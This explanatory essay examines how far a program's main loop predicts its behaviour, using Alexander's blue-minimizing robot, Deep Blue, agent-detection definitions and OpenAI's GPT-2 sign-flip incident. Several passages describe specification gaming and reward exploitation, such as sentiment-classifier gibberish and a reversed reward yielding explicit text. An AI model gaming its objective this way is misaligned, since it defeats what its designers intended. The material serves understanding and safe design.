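# Predicting what an optimising program will do from the code of its main loop

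## What a main loop tells you and what it leaves out

A main loop is the part of a program that repeats for as long as the program runs. On each pass it reads inputs, chooses an action and carries it out. Thermostats, chess engines and warehouse robots all work this way. In an optimising program, the choosing step assigns a number to each available action and takes the action with the best number. "Best" may mean highest, as with points or profit, or lowest, as with cost or error. The two cases differ only by a minus sign, so the rest of this discussion uses the second. From here on, "the value" means the number assigned to an action, and the program takes the action with the lowest value.

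People read such loops to predict what a program will do before it runs. Engineers do this when they review each other's code. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, have long done it with imagined programs that outperform their makers. When a loop is written to minimise a number, the number often goes down, but predicting that it will requires assumptions that are not in the loop. If one of them is false, the program can raise the number instead.

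### The running program

Take a robot with a camera and a laser, whose designers want fewer blue objects in a room. The robot comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), where it fires whenever its camera registers enough blue and forecasts nothing. A commenter under the essay, whom a reply identifies as Wei Dai, proposed a version that looks ahead. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots at will turn some other colour, and treats blue cells as bad. As code, it might look like this:

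```
repeat:
    image   = read_camera()
    actions = list_actions()          # wait, fire at cell 1, fire at cell 2, ...
    for each a in actions:
        predicted[a] = count_blue(forecast(image, a))
    carry_out(the a with the lowest predicted[a])
```

Suppose the picture has sixteen cells and three of them, numbers 4, 9 and 12, are blue. The program can wait or fire at any one cell, which gives it seventeen possible actions. The forecast for waiting or for firing at a grey cell still has three blue cells. Firing at cell 4, 9 or 12 gives a forecast with two, so the program takes one of those three actions. Which one it takes depends on how the last line breaks ties, which the pseudo-code doesn't specify.

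The entries in `actions` are the candidate actions. The function `forecast` is the world model, which predicts what follows from an action, and `count_blue` is the evaluator, which turns a forecast into a value. The last line computes an argmin, which is the action with the smallest value. (An argmax is the action with the largest.) *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimisation as a variant on this pattern, with a space of options, a function from options to scores, and a choice of the option that scores best. It also points out that the pattern assumes outcomes can be treated as a function of actions. The blue robot's code makes that assumption when it passes `forecast` a picture and an action and gets back a single result.

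The loop shows only the argmin and the order of the steps. It calls `read_camera`, `list_actions`, `forecast`, `count_blue` and `carry_out` by name, but their code is elsewhere. The names are labels chosen by a programmer. If someone renamed `count_blue` to `f7`, the robot would behave the same, but a reader of the loop would lose the only hint that it has anything to do with blue. The code inside these functions can also make the obvious reading wrong. If `list_actions` included "turn the camera to the wall", and `forecast` returned the picture that the camera would then take, that action would have a count of zero and the robot would choose it over every shot.

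What the loop does guarantee fits on one line. Write *a\** for the chosen action. Then

predicted[*a\**] ≤ predicted[*a*] for every *a* in `actions`.

This holds whatever the called functions contain, as long as they return numbers the program can compare. It concerns forecasts and the actions on the list.

### Specification, code and behaviour

"The robot minimises blue" can describe what the designers wanted, what the code computes or what the robot does in the room. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications. Analytics India Magazine, reporting on work at the AI company DeepMind, calls them wishes, blueprint and behaviour. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, similarly list defining a system's purpose, building the system and assessing whether it works as specified as separate areas of work. Here,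 "specification" without an adjective means what the designers wanted.

The code can fail to match the specification. Rudner and Toner imagine designers who want a robot to move a mug to a set place within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. They might write a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. That formula has no term for the state of the mug, so a cracked mug delivered on time to the right place would score as well as an intact one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

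Gaps of this kind can be hard to see from the code because the written objective looks so much like the intended one. Rudner and Toner cite a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants' résumés. Amazon wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly and trained it on the résumés of past hires, so the tool in effect gave high ratings to similar résumés. It marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to discover this.

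The other gap is between the code and the behaviour. In an example from Alexander's essay, the robot is in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram into the air. In the searching version, `forecast` predicts that a shot at the hologram will change its colour. The predicted count for that shot is zero, so the program fires. The beam goes through the hologram, which stays blue. On the next pass, the program makes the same forecast and fires again. Every line of code has run as written, but each time the predicted value of the chosen action was zero and its true value, the count that results when the robot acts, was one.

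The two gaps can look alike from outside, since in both cases the designers do not get what they asked for, but they need different repairs. If the evaluator leaves something out, the designers need a new evaluator, because a better world model would only help the program exploit the omission. In the hologram case they need a better world model, and rewriting `count_blue` will not provide one.

### What kind of prediction is wanted

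Someone who asks what a program will do may want to know its exact next action, the eventual outcome, or which actions it will not take. These questions need different evidence, and a main loop that is useless for answering one may be enough to answer another.

To get the exact next action, a person needs the camera picture and the contents of every called function, and must then carry out the computation. For a sixteen-cell grid this takes a few minutes with a pencil, but it becomes impractical once the program looks further ahead. If the robot compared sequences of five actions instead of single actions, with seventeen options per step, there would be about 1.4 million sequences to forecast. A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* (Arbital was an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment) asks whether one could predict a chess computer's moves by running all its calculations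 by hand on paper. In principle one could, but a person can have the code without knowing everything that follows from it. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, makes this point with a dialogue between two programs about to play chess. Both know the rules, and the rules settle whether White can force a win, so the programs conclude that they must already know the answer and have no reason to play. The conclusion is absurd because no computer can search the whole tree of possible games.

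A reader needs to know much less to rule actions out than to predict which one the program will choose. The program never issues a command that is missing from `actions`, and it never takes an action when another on the list has a lower predicted value. If a reader knows only that a shot at a blue cell lowers the forecast count and a shot at a grey cell does not, they can be sure that the robot will not wait or fire at a grey cell while there is a blue cell in the picture, even without knowing which blue cell it will fire at first. However, this rules out only commands, and a command can have effects that its label does not mention. For example, "Fire at cell 9" can also break a window behind that cell.

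People usually care about the eventual outcome. For the room with three blue cells, a natural forecast is that none will remain after three passes. That forecast can be right even if the order of the shots can't be predicted. Chess is the standard example of predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it.

### Foreseeing the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict either man's moves, and if he tried to guess the best move with his own modest skill, he would make the same guess for both. His belief affects how he expects the game to end, because he puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through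 an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident enough of the destination to have booked a flight.

The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies this difficulty of predicting a smarter mind to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers could not play that well, so they must have given up the ability to predict its exact moves. They still knew the criterion it used to choose moves, so they knew it would steer towards winning positions.

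Arbital adds a thought experiment to show what the outcome prediction rests on. Before each move, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its move at random from those same probabilities. The observer's predictions for each move are identical for the two players, but the predicted game results are very different, because Deep Blue searches for winning lines and RandomBlue picks by lottery. If Deep Blue plays a move that seemed unlikely, its opponent should expect to do worse than before, since the machine has probably found a strength in the move that the opponent missed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the opponent should expect to win sooner.

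So a forecast of the outcome is only as good as the estimate of competence behind it. Yudkowsky says he must assume that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He notes that the last is a relation between the driver and the place, so the prediction is no longer justified if the same driver is in a strange city. The margin of competence also matters. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by only 3.5 points to 2.5, according to the University at Buffalo lecture *Chess and Informatics*, so a confident forecast that it would win any particular game would have been unwise.

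The blue robot's evaluator corresponds to the driver's wish, its list of actions and argmin to his planning, and its world model to his knowledge of the city. The loop shows only the argmin. A reader who concludes from "takes the action with the lowest count" that the blue will disappear is assuming that the robot also has a sound evaluator, a useful set of actions and an accurate world model.

Some of Yudkowsky's commenters thought he had made the matter more mysterious than it is. One observed that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, though nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. No one can predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. The thermostat comparison seems right. It shows that the inference requires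 a mechanism that chooses actions for their effect on the result and has enough power to produce that effect, but the mechanism need not be intelligent. A thermostat with a correct loop will still fail to hold 20°C in a hard frost if its radiator is too small.

The same commenter noted that people are confident about a thermostat because they know its mechanism, but confident about Kasparov because of his record, even though they know almost nothing about how he wins. A program that has never run has no record, so confidence about what it will do has to come from understanding its mechanism, including the parts that the main loop calls but doesn't contain.

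### Predictability through design

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that machines far more intelligent than people may still be predictable. One reason he gives is "predictability through design competence". If designers can engineer an agent to stably pursue a goal they have set, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. The prediction is stronger for a more intelligent agent, because it brings more resources to the task. Even before the agent exists, we can predict something about its behaviour if we know who will build it and what goal they will want it to have.

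Anyone who trusts a main loop because competent people wrote it is reasoning this way, but the reasoning depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook. First, the designers must succeed in getting the goal into the machine, which is the step that failed with the mug and the résumés. Second, the goal must stay the same while the machine runs and changes, and Bostrom himself lists circumstances in which an agent would have reason to alter its own final goals. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, but he adds in a note that this does not make it easy in practice to give a machine a particular goal. For the blue robot, the thesis implies that a more accurate world model will never turn a faulty `count_blue` into the function the designers had in mind.

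Bostrom also predicts only that the agent will *pursue* the goal, not that it will reach it. The robot in front of the hologram pursues a count of zero on every pass. Later work has tried to replace trust in the designers with something firmer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a mathematical world model, a mathematical statement of acceptable effects and a verifier to connect them, though such a proof applies to the actual world only as far as the model fits it.

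The number of blue cells can rise even when the program forecasts perfectly and chooses the best available action. Suppose a pipe is leaking blue paint across the floor. The picture now has three blue cells, and the forecast is seven if the program waits and six if it takes the best available shot. The program correctly fires, and the count rises from three to six. The argmin compares the forecasts for the actions with one another, not with the current count. A loop of this form guarantees the lowest predicted value among the actions it considers. Whether the true value falls also depends on the code the loop calls and the world it runs in.

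## Telling a fixed rule from a search over outcomes

So far we have assumed that the program chooses its actions for their results, but many programs follow a fixed rule, which maps an input to an action without forecasting anything. From outside, this can look exactly like the pursuit of a goal. The first step in predicting whether a loop will lower its value is therefore to check that the loop contains a search.

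### Alexander's robot

The original robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* has a camera and a laser on a turret. At each moment it moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and averages the colour values of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue area in the picture, and moves on. As code:

```
repeat:
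    move_forward()
    image = sweep_camera()
    if blue_component(image) > threshold:
        fire_at(blue_area(image))
```

A spectator would call this a machine for destroying blue objects and might guess at its purpose. Alexander suggests it could be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a Department of Homeland Security robot that fights terrorists in blue uniforms. He then describes two situations in which the label gives the wrong prediction. In the room with the hologram, the robot shoots the blue image on every visit and ignores the grey projector, although destroying the projector would remove the blue. In the other, a colour-inverting lens over the camera makes yellow things register as blue, so the robot shoots yellow objects and leaves blue ones alone. It does nothing to stop people from fitting the lens, unless they approach in blue clothes, and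 it doesn't correct for the lens afterwards.

Alexander also imagines giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module that cannot read the robot's code. This intelligence watches its own behaviour and concludes that it is trying to rid the world of blue. Even if it learns exactly how a hologram projector works, the robot will still shoot the hologram. Once the lens is on, it is horrified to know that it is shooting yellow objects, but the robot keeps shooting. The knowledge makes no difference because the line of code that fires the laser takes no input from the side module.

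In Alexander's view, the robot minimises nothing and is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Someone could still call it a minimiser by complicating the goal, perhaps to minimising whatever looks blue to its current visual system, holograms excepted, but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. The Department of Homeland Security may have had a goal, but the code does not contain it.

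Observers could predict the result of Deep Blue's games but not its moves. With the rule robot, they can predict every shot from the picture and the threshold, but whether the blue disappears depends on whether a laser can destroy the blue things in the room.

### A search with the same behaviour

The first commenter under the essay objected that the robot is not a consequentialist, meaning that it does not choose actions for their consequences. Wei Dai accepted the point but doubted that it helped much, because a robot could choose by consequences and still behave the same way. Wei Dai gave the searching version of the robot as an example, and asked what it "actually wants", since the real world is not a grid of coloured cells. Another commenter guessed that it wants to take whichever action leaves the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and added that this rule probably matches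 no coherent preference about the real world.

Asking when the two robots would act differently is more useful for predicting behaviour. The table shows what they do in four rooms. In the last room, a blue lamp outside the camera's view lights up three cells of the picture, and a grey switch within view turns the lamp off if the laser hits it. The "simple forecast" is Wei Dai's, in which a shot always changes a blue cell's colour. The "accurate forecast" correctly models the objects in each room.

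| Room | Rule robot | Search with simple forecast | Search with accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue object | Fires at the object | Fires at the object | Fires at the object |
| Blue hologram, grey projector | Fires at the hologram | Fires at the hologram | Fires at the projector |
| Colour-inverting lens | Fires at yellow objects | Fires at yellow objects | Fires at blue objects, if it forecasts the room and not the picture |
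| Blue lamp, grey switch | Fires at a lit patch | Fires at a lit patch | Fires at the switch |

The rule robot and the search with the simple forecast do the same thing in every room, so a spectator could watch all eight visits without learning which robot contains a search. The search with the accurate forecast acts differently in the lamp room. The simple forecast gives a value of two for shooting a lit patch and three for shooting the switch, so the robot shoots the patch, which stays blue. If `forecast` includes the fact that the patches are lamplight and that the switch controls the lamp, those values become three and zero, so the robot shoots the switch. The rest of the program is unchanged, and shooting the switch was already on the list of actions.

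The searching robot will therefore behave differently from the fixed rule only if it has certain facts. In the hologram room, those facts are that the beam passes through the image and that the image depends on the projector. With the lens, even a perfect forecast of the next camera picture would leave the robot shooting yellow things, because they appear as blue cells. It will shoot blue objects only if its forecast represents the colours in the room and corrects for the lens.

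Two robots can also behave differently for reasons unrelated to search. If the picture contains no blue, all seventeen of the searching program's actions tie at zero. A version that breaks ties at random will shoot at grey cells, while the rule robot will not shoot.

### Changing what an action leads to

The table suggests a test: change what an action leads to, let the program know, and see whether its choice changes.

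Suppose someone replaces the laser with a gun that sprays blue paint over the cell it hits and over one grey cell next to it. In the picture with three blue cells, a shot at a blue cell leaves four, a shot at a grey cell leaves five, and waiting leaves three. If a programmer updates `forecast` to match, the searching program waits, while the rule robot keeps firing and fills the room with blue.

The test works only if `forecast` is updated when the gun is changed. Otherwise the searching program still predicts that a shot at a blue cell will leave two, and it sprays paint as steadily as the rule robot does, so an observer would wrongly conclude that it contains no search. The new information also has to reach the part of the program that makes the choice, which is why updating Alexander's side module had no effect.

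A reader can do much of this without running the code, by finding the line that picks the action and tracing its inputs. The program searches over outcomes if those inputs include a prediction of what each action would cause, and if the predictions would change with the facts about the world.

A loop that takes an argmin can still be following a fixed rule. For example, a loop could give a score of 0 to a shot at any blue cell and 1 to every other action, then take the action with the lowest score. It compares candidates, but its scores don't depend on what a shot does, so it is equivalent to the rule robot and the paint gun would not change its choice. Wei Dai's robot is closer to this than it first appears, because it *always* predicts that a blue cell will change colour. If that prediction is a constant in the code, evidence about holograms or paint cannot affect the choice until someone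 rewrites `forecast`.

In the same comment thread, Vladimir Nesov proposed a definition of a goal that includes this test. Suppose a fact about the future, *O*, depends on an action, *A*. For example, the number of blue cells will be zero if the robot hits the switch and three if it waits. If this dependence explains why the robot took the action, Nesov treats the action as a decision and *O* as something the decision is about. The more of the action the dependence explains, the better *O* qualifies as the goal. In the lamp room, the dependence explains why the well-informed searching robot shoots the switch. It doesn't explain the rule robot's shot, because that robot would have fired the same shot if the dependence had been different.

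The proposal also rules out the trick of describing any machine as having the goal of doing exactly what it does. Nesov argued that an action's dependence on itself is a trivial identity, too simple to explain why the machine took one action and not another. For the robot with the mistaken grid, he thought an observer should ask how the action depends on its actual consequences, whatever the robot's model contains. If the model is bad enough, the actual consequences will not explain the action, and one might describe the robot as optimising a world different from ours. Another commenter doubted that anyone could work out such dependences from black-box behaviour. Nesov planned two posts to develop the idea, but later wrote that his draft of the first was no good.

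### The test as a definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises a closely related idea. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

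Their main worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change goes left. It would also switch sides if the cheese stayed put and the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way.

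To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, with a "mechanism" variable that sets how that variable depends on its causes. The slip probability and the mouse's decision rule are both mechanisms. The experimenter varies one mechanism while holding the others fixed and checks whether the decision rule changes. The equivalent of "letting the program know" is to apply the change in every round of a repeated game, so that the mouse has a chance to learn about it. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has settled into a habit, would be a different test.

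Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the slip probability, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter removes all effects of the mouse's choice, the mouse also stops adapting to the cheese's location. This confirms that it had been adapting because of what its choice could bring about.

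The paper proves that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the objectives if five assumptions hold. One is that agents respond optimally to every intervention, which few real programs will do. A program that does not adapt may have no search, or a search too weak to find the better action. Another assumption is that no two agents share an objective. If a human and a robot have the same objective, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model of the blue robot left out the blue count, the procedure could identify the camera picture as the objective, because the count is computed from it.

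MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise the more basic problem that the definition does not say what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only if they are included. They also regard the method as theoretical, with no practical way to apply it. These problems are less serious for someone reading a main loop than for someone studying a black box, because the reader can see in the code which function holds the forecast and can change it.

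### Where the adapting happens

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewired heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same is true of Alexander's robot, which does not adapt to holograms, though a department that learned about them could order a different robot.

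Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander with a case in which this separation between maker and machine is less clear. Suppose the robot was trained by reinforcement learning, a process that adjusted its behaviour by rewarding it for blasting blue objects in various scenarios. The robot would then seem to have been designed to minimise blue after all, though not very well. Yet training could produce exactly the threshold rule that Alexander wrote by hand. We would then be inclined to describe two robots with identical code differently because of their histories.

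The prediction depends on whether training is still running. Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but they say the finished policy generally is not an agent, because it is frozen. A robot with a frozen policy will keep shooting at the hologram. If training continues in the hologram room and wasted shots get no reward, the robot may stop. A trained network could also contain its own search, which a reader would not find in the main loop.

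Armstrong was interested in repairing the robot. He sketched a version that detects that most of the blue things it is rewarded for destroying are cancer cells. It then treats its reward as a noisy approximation of what its programmers wanted, and asks them whether they meant blue things or cancer cells. He stressed that this behaviour would not arise naturally and would have to be designed in.

### Judging from behaviour alone

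Sometimes an observer has neither the code nor the means to experiment. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask what such an observer can conclude from a record of inputs and outputs. They call a system a device when one describes it directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when one describes it by the function it optimises. The observer starts with even odds and works out how probable the recorded actions are under a weighted mixture of device descriptions, *M*<sub>d</sub>, and under a weighted mixture of agent descriptions, *M*<sub>g</sub>. Bayes' rule then gives

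P(agent | record) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

One test of the method used a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, it follows a table that gives a move for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations and about 10<sup>14</sup> possible tables. If it is an agent, it heads for one of the four balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of roughly 940 to 1. It also classified as an agent a triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough.

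Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In one run, the triangle started towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device description fitted this path far better than any agent with a single fixed goal, but when the observer also allowed agents that switch goals, the agent description fitted much better. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and make it part of their definition.

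Their approach can also classify a fixed rule as an agent. The Go program AlphaGo contains a policy network that can play at a high level without looking ahead. The network maps positions to moves, but describing that mapping would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. Kenton and colleagues object that a method based only on what a system actually does may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that the method has trouble with very simple systems. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour can already be described so briefly that mentioning a goal cannot shorten the description.

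Each definition suits a different kind of forecast. While the rules of Go stay the same, "it will try to win" is an excellent guide to how the policy network will play. If the rules changed so that the smaller territory won, the frozen network would still play for the larger one, while a program that searched using the new rules would play for the smaller. So we can use a record of a program's behaviour to predict what it will do in familiar conditions without knowing whether it searches, but to predict what it will do in changed conditions we need the intervention test or the code.

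### The same fold for opposite reasons

Behaviour can also leave the aim itself unclear. Armstrong illustrates this with a poker player, Alice, who may want to beat Bob or may want to lose to him to get into his good graces. Her algorithm computes

P_win = *a* · *h*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*) · *h*<sub>2</sub>

and calls if P_win is above 0.5. Otherwise it folds. The number *h*<sub>1</sub> rates her cards against a random hand, *h*<sub>2</sub> estimates her chances from Bob's manner, and the weight *a* sets how much each one counts. Suppose her cards are strong but Bob looks confident, so that *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0.2. Reversing the comparison sign gives a player who tries to lose.

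| | *a* = 1 (cards only) | *a* = 0 (Bob's manner only) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls if P_win > 0.5 | Calls | Folds |
| Calls if P_win < 0.5 | Folds | Calls |

If Alice folds, she may be trying to win and judging by Bob's confidence, or trying to lose and judging by her own cards. She still folds if we change both the sign of her goal and the weight she gives each clue.

Watching more hands helps an experimenter only if they include one where the two aims lead to different actions. If Alice has weak cards and Bob is nervous, the two estimates might be 0.2 and 0.9, and both the player who wants to win and the player who wants to lose would call. If Alice has strong cards and Bob is nervous, both estimates are 0.9, so the player who wants to win calls and the player who wants to lose folds.

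The code shows the sign and the weight, but this settles the matter only if *h*<sub>2</sub> measures what it is described as measuring. If *a* is set to 0, replacing *h*<sub>2</sub> with 1 − *h*<sub>2</sub> and reversing the sign leaves Alice's choice the same in every possible hand. The changed program could belong to someone who wants to lose and reads Bob correctly, or to someone who wants to win and has mislabelled the estimate. Armstrong would look for evidence in how *h*<sub>2</sub> connects to the rest of the program. If it is updated in the right direction each time Bob shows his cards, there is good reason to treat it as an estimate of Alice's chances.

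A score for goal-directedness can have the same gap. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given objective than by guessing at random. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can see the cheese. It scores 0.69 if it always walks towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80 per cent of the time, and zero if it chooses at random. A mouse that always walks *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. They acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. Likewise, a high score for the blue robot would show that the number of blue cells affects its choices, but not whether it picks the action with the lowest count or, because of a misplaced minus sign, the highest.

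## Checking whether the loop pushes the value down or up

Suppose someone changes "lowest" to "highest" in the last line of the blue robot's program, or leaves in a stray minus sign that has the same effect. The program still forecasts, counts and compares without an error message. In the picture with three blue cells, it now waits or fires at a grey cell, since those actions have the highest forecast count. The count stays at three because no action on the list can add blue. If the robot has the paint gun, though, the reversed rule makes it shoot a grey cell, which leaves five blue cells.

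### How signs go wrong

Programmers usually call a score a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. The computer stores both as ordinary numbers, so a type checker, which stops a program from using text where a number belongs, will accept a reward where the code needs a loss.

A minus sign can make a loop that maximises its score minimise a count, and that sign may be in a different file from the loop. Suppose the evaluator returns minus the number of blue cells and the loop takes the action with the highest score. The highest score goes with the fewest blue cells, so the robot works, although its loop looks like a maximiser. A programmer who "corrects" the loop to take the lowest score will break it. A reader can find the direction by following the number from the evaluator to the comparison and counting the reversals. Each minus sign is one reversal, and so is choosing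 the highest instead of the lowest. An even total pushes the count down and an odd total pushes it up.

Training code often reverses a sign on purpose. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, from an online course on training language models with human feedback, multiplies each text's "advantage" (the amount by which its reward exceeds the average) by the logarithm of the text's probability, averages the results and puts a minus sign in front. A comment in the code explains the sign: "negative because we minimize". Training software lowers whatever it receives as a loss, so it makes the better texts more probable with the minus sign and less probable without it.

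Published formulas can have the wrong sign too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines a "loss" as the average logarithm of the probability a model gives to the option a person chose. Better predictions raise this average, so a program that minimised the formula as printed would learn to predict people's choices as badly as possible.

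A maximum inside a minimising program can also be correct. Suppose a child with blue paint gets a turn after each of the robot's shots. If the robot fires at cell 4, the child can leave either one blue cell or six. If it fires at cell 9, the child can leave three or four. A search that takes the minimum at both turns chooses cell 4 and predicts one blue cell, which is right only if the child is helping. If the child wants more blue, the search should take the maximum at the child's turn and the minimum at the robot's. That gives six for cell 4 and four for cell 9, so the robot fires at cell 9. Many game-playing programs handle both players with one function and negate the result at each change of turn. If a programmer leaves out one negation, the program can choose moves that suit its opponent.

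### The GPT-2 run

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI ran into a sign error while training GPT-2, a language model, to continue book excerpts in a "positive and happy" way. Human labelers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a network that assigns a number *r*(*x*, *y*) to a continuation *y* of an excerpt *x*. They then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that scored well.

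A high score does not guarantee readable text. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the labelers with an automatic sentiment classifier and trained GPT-2 on its score alone. The model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97 per cent positive. To prevent this, the main method subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model's text:

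*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log( π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*) ).

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training writes *y* after *x*, ρ(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the original GPT-2, and β is a positive weight. If training has made a continuation ten times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1, *R* drops by about 0.23. The logarithm's average over what the model in training writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training raises *R*, so the value in our sense is −*R*. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* still teaches this objective, a learned reward minus a KL penalty.

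A refactor, a rewrite that is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, introduced the error. According to Ziegler and colleagues, it reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. GPT-2 then optimised for negative sentiment while the penalty kept its output close to natural language. Labelers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocuous the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the same account and calls the result "maximally bad output".

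Two reversals could have left the penalty working if the "reward" that changed sign was the whole total, *R*. If the bug had instead reversed *r* and the penalty once each, the penalty would have become a bonus for drifting, and the output would have been gibberish. If *p* is the penalty, the correct total is *r* − *p*. Reversing the penalty gives *r* + *p*, and reversing the total then gives −*r* − *p*, so the penalty has changed sign twice and *r* only once. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai, proposes the same explanation, with one inverted piece of code used in both places. It also notes that OpenAI never revealed the exact details, so this is a conjecture.

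| Reversed in the code | Net sign of *r* | Net sign of *p* | Text that training produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | + | − | Natural and cheerful |
| Penalty only | + | + | Gibberish with a high score from the reward model |
| Total only | − | + | Gibberish with a low score |
| Penalty and total | − | − | Natural text with as low a score as possible |

Ziegler and colleagues report results for the top and bottom rows, and the mathematics gives the other two. When the penalty works, the best possible policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to

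ρ(*y*|*x*) · e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup>.

Reversing *r* changes the sign of the exponent but leaves ρ in place, so text that the original model would almost never write remains unlikely unless its score is extreme. When the penalty has the wrong sign, moving away from the original model increases the training objective. The best policy then puts all its probability on the single continuation with the largest value of *r* − β log ρ (or −*r* − β log ρ if the reward is reversed too). The term −β log ρ grows as the text becomes less probable, and the least probable strings are mostly nonsense.

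Anyone who read a sample from either of the middle rows would see at once that training had failed. The sentences in the bottom row are fluent, so a reader has to know the model's purpose to see that they are wrong. That mistake would have been easy to spot in this case because the content was so extreme, but it could be harder to spot in the summaries that Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write. Under their instructions, a summary was bad if it included information missing from the source, so a reversed reward might have produced well-written summaries full of invented facts.

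The labelers were right to reject explicit text, but because the sign was reversed, each rejection trained the model to produce more of it. More or better labels would not have fixed this, and a more accurate reward model would only have helped training find the text the labelers disliked most.

### Cheap tests of direction

A programmer can check which way the loop pushes the value by offering the program one plainly better action and one plainly worse one. For the blue robot, the test needs only a picture with one blue cell and a choice between firing at it and waiting, but it must run the whole program. For GPT-2, the programmer can take one excerpt with two continuations, one cheerful and one explicit, run a single training update on the pair, and see which becomes more probable. Both continuations should be fluent so that the result depends on the reward. In the faulty run, the explicit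 one would have become more probable.

This wouldn't test the penalty, because the two models are identical before the first update and the logarithm is zero. After some training, a programmer could take a text to which the new model assigns a higher probability than the original does, and check that raising β lowers the text's total. The faulty run would have passed this check, but a run with only the penalty reversed would have failed.

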